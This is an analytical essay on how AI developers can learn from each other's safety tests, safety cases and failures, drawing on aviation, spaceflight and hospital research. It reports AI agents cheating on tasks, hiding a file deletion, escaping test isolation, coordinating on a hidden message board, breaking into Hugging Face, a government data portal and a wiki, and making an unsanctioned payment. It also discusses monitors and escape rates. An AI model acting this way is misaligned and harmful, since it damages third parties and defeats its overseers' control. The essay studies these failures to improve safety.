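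VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as explaining that there are too many ways to design such tests for any one research team to explore. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise expects joint testing to expose blind spots particular to one company. Anthropic's later experiments suggest another benefit. A developer is unlikely to have trained its models on a competitor's private tests, so a good result on them is less likely to reflect preparation for those specific tests.

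The tests produced unflattering results for both companies. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini the most likely to comply with malicious requests. But OpenAI's o3 appeared better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. That result is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to want it.

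Even a clear difference in test results may not be enough for a company to decide what to copy, as the tests of factual accuracy showed. When the Claude models were unsure, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more false statements. A hypothetical model that declines 70 of 100 questions might get 20 right and 10 wrong, while one that declines only 10 might get 50 right and 40 wrong. The second model gives two and a half times as many correct answers but also four times as many wrong ones.

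Which of them has the better policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much the user loses by not getting an answer. These determine the payoff, but the test measured neither. Both also vary by use, so a policy that suits medical advice may be a poor one for suggesting story titles.

Each company could learn from the exercise where its models were weaker than a competitor's. To find out why, the two would also have had to compare their training methods, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

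### Comparable cheating rates with unknown causes

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results that let outsiders compare many more models on the same tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to satisfy the scoring system without properly doing its job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

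The benchmark puts each agent through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. The results differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
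| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

These figures are an advance for developers looking for practices to copy, because they measure behavior instead of promises and cover the same scenarios for every model. They may also be relevant to more serious dangers, since Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in worse ways.

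A low cheating rate could have many causes. OpenAI may have removed loopholes from its training tasks, penalized the cheating it found, or taught its models why cheating is wrong. It may also have trained them on similar scenarios, or the models may be better at recognizing tests. CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and suspect that the tendency depends on training and alignment techniques. Those techniques are among the hardest practices for competitors to observe.

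Cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same company. Google's two Gemini 4 models in the table were released less than a week apart, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. A company-wide practice such as a safety framework is unlikely to explain that gap, because it covers both models. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's researchers can look up what changed between the two models, but competitors can see only that the rate fell.

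Which developer is best to imitate also depends on the danger. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against it, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's did better on cheating. A developer that copied everything from the leader on one benchmark could become worse on another.

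Small differences in a score can matter more or less than they seem to, depending on how people use the model. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, a single attempt at an attack succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95 percent chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies may ban them, but a low success rate per attempt may still be poor protection against a persistent attacker.

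Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but a developer could still write its own scenarios in the same style, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test. The developer's position on the tracker might then improve much more than its agents' behavior elsewhere. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

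### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other high-risk industries have long used safety cases. Readers of a test score have to decide for themselves what it implies about safety, whereas the writers of a safety case have to explain and defend how their evidence shows that the system is safe enough.

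Suppose a developer wants to show that AI agents in training will not reach outside computers unnoticed. It has a sealed test environment that stops 99 percent of escape attempts and a monitor that caught 90 percent of ordinary escape attempts in testing. If the safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. If every attempt that gets past the test environment also gets past the monitor, the rate is one in 100. The developer could publish the same two scores in either case. In a safety case, it would have to state and justify the assumption that the monitor works equally well on attempts that get past the test environment, and a reviewer could challenge that assumption.

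In September 2026, OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability makes models more complex in unexpected ways. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigations.

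OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure supports a safety case only alongside evidence about how long people take to notice a problem and how much damage an agent can do before they act.

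Competitors can learn more from a published safety case than from a score, because they can see why the developer believes its safeguards are sufficient. But they may copy the argument without the evidence. A competitor could reproduce the two-safeguard argument above almost word for word, including the claim that its monitor catches 90 percent of what gets through. That figure came from one company's monitor watching that company's agents, so the competitor would have to measure its own. A reader who could not inspect the measurements might find both documents equally convincing.

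A developer can make the same mistake with its own earlier work. If it reuses last year's safety case for a new model, the argument may still sound convincing even though the evidence is about the old model. The rates of many kinds of misbehavior changed substantially between OpenAI's successive models, so a developer may need to replace the evidence far more often than the argument.

British military aviation provides an example of a safety argument without adequate evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the document had missed the key dangers and that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully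 for 30 years.

The Nimrod safety case shows that a formal argument can rely on the same weak evidence it should have replaced, in this case a long record without a disaster. It is a single example, so it does not show that safety cases usually fail. An AI model's safety case would be easier to check if the developer stated in advance which results would prove it wrong, such as a monitor missing more than a certain share of staged escape attempts. A competitor could then stage the same attempts against its own monitor and have some evidence of its own before copying the conclusion.

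## Learning from other organizations' failures and near misses

Test scores and safety cases stand in for outcomes that developers rarely see. A visible failure is a real outcome, and competitors can study it without suffering the damage. It can also be much stronger evidence than a clean record. Researchers have studied whether organizations learn from failure in spaceflight, aviation, railroads and banking, where serious failures are hard to hide.

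### Learning from one's own failures

In 2010 the management scholars Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published a study of orbital launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, and 426 of those launches failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

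Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the lessons faded. After a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, organizations would lose half their knowledge from a failure in six years and half their knowledge from a success in eight months. But they had learned very little from success to begin with. In a passage quoted in the blog post *celebrate failure part 1* (2012), Madsen and Desai say that the effect of past successes was indistinguishable from zero, though they add that organizations may still be able to learn from success.

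Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which failures teach the most. They studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An incident is an event that affects safety, or could, without causing a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured their variety with an index:

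variety = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four causes of different kinds scores 1.39.

Airlines averaged about four events per 100,000 departures. Each additional event in an airline's recent past was associated with a rate only 0.04 lower, while more varied causes were associated with a bigger difference. The later rate was 0.88 lower when the causes within each event were more varied by one standard deviation, and 1.66 lower when causes varied more across an airline's events.

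One airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety in accidents might help an airline learn. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to put back another plane's engine covers. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline examined them together and found that both crews had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might have just blamed the pilots. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps finding the same loophole in its tests may just patch it each time. Three different failures could lead it to notice that all of them followed a rushed release.

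In the airline evidence, the effects of having more events and having more varied causes are hard to separate, because companies with more events also tended to have more varied causes (the correlation was 0.82). Variety also did not benefit the largest airlines. Airlines with more single-cause accidents of a given type later had fewer of that type, so repetition did help in that case.

### Learning from other people's accidents

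Madsen and Desai reported that launch organizations learned from others' failures as well as their own, but found no significant learning from others' successes. Their results suggest that a developer should pay more attention to a competitor's failed safeguards than to its smooth releases.

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analyzed the cost of accidents at the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They found that a railroad learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads' experience when its accident rate was far from its aspiration level, the rate it treated as satisfactory.

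In their later study *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) distinguished four ways a railroad can learn from accidents. It can analyze its own accidents, imitate another railroad's response, adopt recommendations from an outside agency's investigation of a particular accident, or comply with new rules based on accident patterns across the industry. They found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that they learned from others through outside recommendations and regulation. A developer that merely hears about a competitor's failure may therefore learn much less than one that reads an independent investigation of it.

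Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that failures and near-failures among US commercial banks and savings institutions did more to help a bank survive when they happened in its local market than when they happened elsewhere. Survival is an awkward measure of learning, because when a local bank closes, its rivals can take over its customers. Near-failures help separate the effect of learning from that of reduced competition, since the troubled bank stays open and keeps competing.

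Organizations do not always act on the failures and risks they see. The Space Review describes how the US Air Force changed its launch procedures after watching NASA's failures. But NASA repeated the countdown mistakes of the 1986 Challenger launch a year later, when it lost an Atlas Centaur rocket. Its centers tended to dismiss each other's lessons as irrelevant. Haunschild and Sullivan report that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made them.

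The statistical studies also disagree about whose failures are most useful. Lapre and Cravey (2022) examined 965 Formula One races between 1950 and 2017. After a driver's own car failed, the driver's chance of winning a later race rose by about 2 percent of its previous value. Teammates' car failures had no clear effect, but their wins helped about as much as the driver's own car failures.

### How random data can look like learning

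Interviews and workplace observation give a less hopeful picture than most of these statistics. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) cites research by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the everyday problems their nurses encountered. Edmondson also asked executives how many failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but admitted that people treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy, which gives employees good reason not to report failures.

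Bennett and Snyder suspected that a common statistical method was producing some of the apparent learning. Researchers often estimate an equation like this one:

chance of failure = α + β₁ × past successes + β₂ × past failures

If β₂ is negative, organizations with more past failures are less likely to fail again, and researchers interpret this as learning.

A short record from a hypothetical organization shows what can go wrong. The organization's chance of failure is always one in four, but by luck its failures are evenly spaced.

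| Attempt | Past successes | Past failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |

Fitting the equation to these eight attempts gives β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = −0.9. Each success seems to raise the chance of failure by 30 percentage points, and each failure seems to lower it by 90.

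The error comes from the way failures divide the record into stretches. The number of past failures stays the same within a stretch, and every completed stretch is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the stretch's count of successes is highest, so successes appear dangerous. But the organization accumulates more successes over time without failing more often. The equation can fit that fact only if past failures have a protective effect that cancels out the apparent danger of successes. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

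A second problem makes such results look more certain than they are. In a running total, one unlucky failure affects every later value. Statisticians call a series in which shocks have permanent effects a unit root process. The usual significance test assumes that these effects fade, and when they don't, it gives false positives more often than the intended 5 percent of the time.

Bennett and Snyder demonstrated both problems with random data. They simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1 percent chance of failure. In one example, the equation indicated that each past failure cut the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the entire risk. After repeating the exercise with 1,000 random data sets, they reported that the equation would correctly show no effect less than 1 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share of false alarms closer to half. The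 two statements are hard to reconcile, but under either one the equation produces false alarms far too often.

Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. With the usual equation, each past death at a transplant center appeared to reduce the next patient's risk by 0.17 percentage points. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent reduction averaged 0.35 points, about twice as much, even though the random data contained no learning.

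An alternative is to count only the failures in a recent window, such as the last five attempts. This method found no effect on average in random data, and it estimated the effect correctly in simulations where each recent failure lowered the risk by one percentage point.

The corrected method showed no direct evidence of learning in more than 111,000 transplants at 154 centers between 1989 and 2011. If a patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was about 0.7 percentage points higher than usual (the average was a little over 1 percent). Deaths further back in the last ten operations had no clear association with the outcome. The increase after a death might reflect a temporary problem at the center, such as a shortage of experienced staff.

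The transplant test has limits. The records identify centers but not surgeons, so learning by individual surgeons could go undetected. A window of ten operations may also be too short to show improvement at a hospital that spends a year investigating a death before changing its procedures. Bennett and Snyder say their results do not show that organizations fail to learn from failure.

### Which findings the objection affects

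Bennett and Snyder named the launch, railroad and airline studies, along with a study of heart surgeons, as examples of a similar design, but they did not re-analyze each one. How far the objection applies depends on how each study counts past failures.

| Study | How it counts past failures | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai, launches | Running totals of failures and successes | Directly, though the allowance for forgetting may weaken it |
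| Dahlin and Baum (2007), railroads | Logarithms of accident and operating experience | Probably, though the logarithms may weaken it |
| Lapre and Cravey, Formula One | Running totals of failures and wins | Probably, for drivers' own failures |
| Haunschild and Sullivan, airlines | Last three years, with recent events weighted more | Less, because old events drop out |

The airline study therefore holds up better than its place on the list suggests, and its main finding is about the variety of causes, which Bennett and Snyder did not test. Its evidence on learning from others is weaker, because Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience in miles flown, not accidents. Better aircraft or stricter rules could also explain the improvement they found among airlines with diverse fleets.

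Studies of other organizations' failures avoid part of the problem, because a competitor's rocket failure does not end a stretch in one's own launch record. The induced slope therefore does not arise in the same way. But the industry's cumulative failures can only increase, so if technology improves over the same period, failures elsewhere will seem to make everyone safer even if nobody learns from them.

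Researchers have been slow to act on the objection. Lapre and Cravey used running totals five years after it appeared. An award citation from the Academy of Management describes the faulty design as common wherever researchers study accumulated experience, including experience with acquisitions and alliances. According to the citation, close observation of a few organizations is more informative than a large-sample study that lacks the remedies, which is an unusual conclusion for a field that tends to trust large samples.

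Experiments avoid the problem because researchers can control who fails. *Not Learning From Failure* reports five experiments in which 1,674 participants answered questions with two possible answers and heard whether they were right. Being told "wrong" reveals the correct answer as clearly as being told "right," yet participants remembered less after failures than after successes. These were individuals answering quiz questions, and an organization can appoint investigators to examine failures, but it is a mistake to assume that people learn from a failure automatically.

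### When a near miss looks like a success

Near misses are more common than disasters and do much less harm, so they could give organizations many more chances to learn, but people often treat them as successes. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission continued, and NASA investigated very little. Foam also struck the shuttle Columbia in January 2003, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. This time investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

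A near miss shows both that something went wrong and that it didn't end in disaster, and people who treat it as a success use at most the second fact. Suppose a spacecraft's design is either sound or dangerous. Foam strikes the sound design on 1 flight in 100 and the dangerous one on 1 in 10. A strike destroys the sound design 1 time in 100 and the dangerous one 1 time in 5. The chance that a spacecraft is struck on a given flight and survives is therefore about 1% for the sound design and 8% for the dangerous one, so seeing this happen should make observers much more worried that the design is dangerous. Someone who records only that the spacecraft came home will instead become very slightly more confident that it is sound.

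In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. Participants read about a manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped a check under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third a problem arose but by luck did no harm. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favorably than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In a separate task about operating a Mars rover, people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

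Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin extended this work in 2012 to hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. They distinguished between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not happen and as one that almost happened. The first view encouraged people to take more risk. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (Kutsch, Siala and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding that people were more likely to take corrective action when they thought of the event as something that "almost happened."

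The wording of an incident report could therefore affect what competitors learn from it. "Our monitoring stopped the agent" sounds like a success, while "The agent got past two safeguards, and the third stopped it" can describe the same event but shows other developers how little protection remained. It is less certain that the second wording would change a company's decisions, because the experiments measured individuals' responses to short scenarios.

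Someone has to recognize and report a near miss before anyone can interpret it. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed nurses at a hospital in China. Only 33 percent could pick out the correct definition of a near miss from four choices. About half said they rarely or never reported mistakes caught before they affected a patient, and 4 percent said they always did. Nurses often fixed the immediate problem and moved on, so nobody else could learn from it. Much the same happens when an engineer restarts a misbehaving AI agent without recording what happened.

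### The Challenger launch decision

A series of near misses can be more misleading than one, because each safe outcome seems to confirm the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber O-ring seals failed to contain hot gas in one of its boosters. Engineers had found damaged seals on boosters from earlier flights. The design was not supposed to allow any damage, but each time the engineers analyzed the damage, they concluded that the remaining margin was acceptable. The shuttle kept returning safely, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them.

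Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that people mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, although the phrase can suggest that they knowingly broke the rules. The standard had shifted one decision at a time. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments offer a psychological explanation for part of this shift. People who saw each damaged seal as proof that the system could tolerate damage would have felt safer after every flight. Experiments with individuals cannot explain the whole case, since Vaughan also emphasized schedule pressure, NASA's culture and how information moved through the agency.

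The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Much of the discussion was about earlier flights with damaged seals. Those flights had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights with seal temperatures of 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

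Anyone who studies failures also needs to know about the occasions when nothing went wrong. A list of AI incidents might show that most of them involved agents with internet access. That would be a reason for concern if few agents had internet access, but not if nearly all did. Competitors usually see the incidents, if anything, and not the thousands of uneventful runs that would put them in context.

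### Getting more out of a single event

*Experiencing the Improbable* explains that one can treat a rare event as a probability to estimate from its frequency or as an unusual experience to make sense of. The rule of three belongs to the first approach and is of little use when there are only one or two events to count. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, by March and colleagues, explores the second approach.

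Their first suggestion is to study a single event in more detail. A single accident follows from many decisions, and people can examine each one separately. After an AI agent escapes from a test environment, for instance, investigators could ask who approved its permissions, when the first alert appeared, why nobody acted on it and what the staff expected to happen. Some answers may reveal problems that could cause a different accident. Haunschild and Sullivan's finding about varied causes gives this advice some support, since a detailed investigation tends to find more than one cause.

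March and colleagues also recommend interpreting the same event in several ways. An engineer may blame a software flaw, a manager a rushed schedule, and a safety researcher a badly trained model. These explanations lead to different remedies, and an organization that settles on one too early will not look for evidence of the others. People with different responsibilities may also disagree about whether the outcome was good. The team that stopped the agent may be proud of stopping it, while the team that designed the test environment has reason to worry.

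The most ambitious suggestion is to learn from near misses and from imagined histories, in which people ask how an event could have turned out if a few details had been different. Both can enlarge a very small sample. If a company had no accidents in 24 months but six near misses, and each near miss had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming an accident, the company could have expected 0.3 accidents in that period, or 0.0125 a month. That estimate is much more specific than the upper bound of 12 percent a month that the accident-free record alone supports.

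The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 20, which is a judgment. If the real chance was 1 in 200, the rate falls to 0.00125 a month. Near misses help only if someone can estimate how likely they were to become accidents. Nobody can rerun a near collision between two planes to find out, but an AI developer could sometimes run the experiment, for example by replaying an agent's escape attempt 100 times in a sealed copy of the system and counting how often the last safeguard fails.

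It can be unclear whether a near miss shows that a system is dangerous or safe. March and colleagues observe that a near collision between two planes is evidence of danger because they came so close, and evidence of safety because the pilots avoided a crash. The facts of the event alone do not determine which to emphasize, so an airline might reasonably conclude that its pilots are skilled, that its routes are dangerous, or both.

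Organizations often deal with this uncertainty by agreeing on one account of what happened. A shared account lets people act together, but March and colleagues warn that it may still be wrong. For years, the people responsible for the shuttle's boosters largely agreed that the damage to the seals was an acceptable risk.

The same danger exists across an industry if a dozen AI developers all accept one company's explanation of a failure. They would learn more if the company published its logs and several other developers worked out their own explanations before comparing them. They could then test the points on which the explanations conflicted.

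## What the AI incident disclosures of 2026 taught

AI developers had few detailed accounts of each other's failures until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI later published a long account of the break-in, let outside researchers examine its records, and began to disclose other cases. Competitors could now study real failures of the kind their own safety practices are meant to prevent, including some that had stayed hidden for months.

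### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in grew out of a test of its models' hacking skills. To see what the models could do, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than the models it offers customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They then entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into part of OpenAI's research network. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity.

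METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

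Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve legitimately. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked.

Early news reports said that the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many could already work out the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. The explanation affects what a competitor should copy. A developer that accepts the first explanation might hide its answers better, while one that accepts METR's might also remove impossible tasks from its tests and train agents to stop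 when they are stuck.

METR's investigation concentrated on a single week in July and did not cover OpenAI's response. The researchers had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says this removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

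### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI's timeline shows how many chances the company had to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's security team starts repairing the affected system, and the hacking tests later resume |
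| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the alert. The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They had the system repaired and treated a near miss as an ordinary fault.

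OpenAI also had monitors that could have helped. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and flag suspicious plans. The company used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test.

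These results come close to measuring the payoff that developers usually cannot see, because OpenAI could compare what happened without a safeguard with what would probably have happened with it. A competitor can learn much more from that comparison than from knowing only that OpenAI monitors its agents. But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar failure. An early alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and nobody acted in time on what the team saw in May.

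### How other failures came to light

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. Outsiders also exposed what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. A day after they published their findings in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

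OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said in a statement that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Under that practice, a failure with no obvious victim could easily go unreported until the next publication.

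OpenAI found other cases itself, often long after they happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by October 16, most of them from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment on June 26 from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

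Delays like these also matter to the affected organizations. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June, and that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." For about three months, OpenAI gave the government no warning that would have led it to check the portal.

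The public cases may be a small fraction of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources said that some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Many attempts to get around safeguards had failed, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

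Victims and outside researchers can find only the failures that leave traces outside a developer's own systems. The rest stay hidden unless the developer looks for them and then tells people.

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced rules for publishing cases of misalignment, along with six new reports. The rules cover unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

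Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the procedure works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time limit for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organizations | Longer |

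OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security concerns and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if others disagree. The company says it favors disclosure even when unsure how significant a case is.

The time limits on publishing would have done little to shorten most of the delay in the cryptocurrency case, because at least nine weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the payment. The slowest track also covers many of the cases that other organizations most need to hear about, because their own systems may be affected. OpenAI's leaders still have the final say, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases employees have flagged without success.

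OpenAI already had some reporting duties under the European Union's code of practice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, companies that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. These reports go to regulators, so competitors may learn nothing from them. Thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki also do not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's procedure fills part of this gap because it covers misbehavior that has not harmed anyone.

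Publicity can also influence what a developer discloses. A report that an AI model carried out a sophisticated attack embarrasses the developer but also advertises the model's capabilities. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement of the break-in was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Concern about publicity can also make a company more cautious. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI kept a candid account of another misbehaving model off its official social media account because it might look like hype. Neither motive has much to do with how useful a case would be to other developers.

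### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents that outsiders see depends on four things:

visible incidents = failures per run × number of runs × detection rate × share disclosed

Suppose developers A and B each complete 1,000 runs of an AI agent:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 6 |
| Share detected | 90% | 20% |
| Share of detected failures disclosed | 100% | 50% |
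| Expected visible incidents | 1.8 | 0.6 |

B's agents fail three times as often as A's, but B seems three times as safe. A competitor that imitated whichever developer reports the fewest incidents would choose B and might copy its poor monitoring.

If B improved its monitoring to A's level and disclosed everything, its visible incidents would rise from 0.6 to 5.4 without any change in how its agents behaved. Even if B halved its failure rate at the same time, outsiders would see 2.7 incidents, more than four times as many as before. A sudden rise in disclosures, such as OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026, can therefore accompany an improvement in safety.

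The number of incidents on a public list depends heavily on what companies publish, so it is a poor measure of how safe their agents are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. By mid-October, OpenAI's own page listed 19 incidents. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

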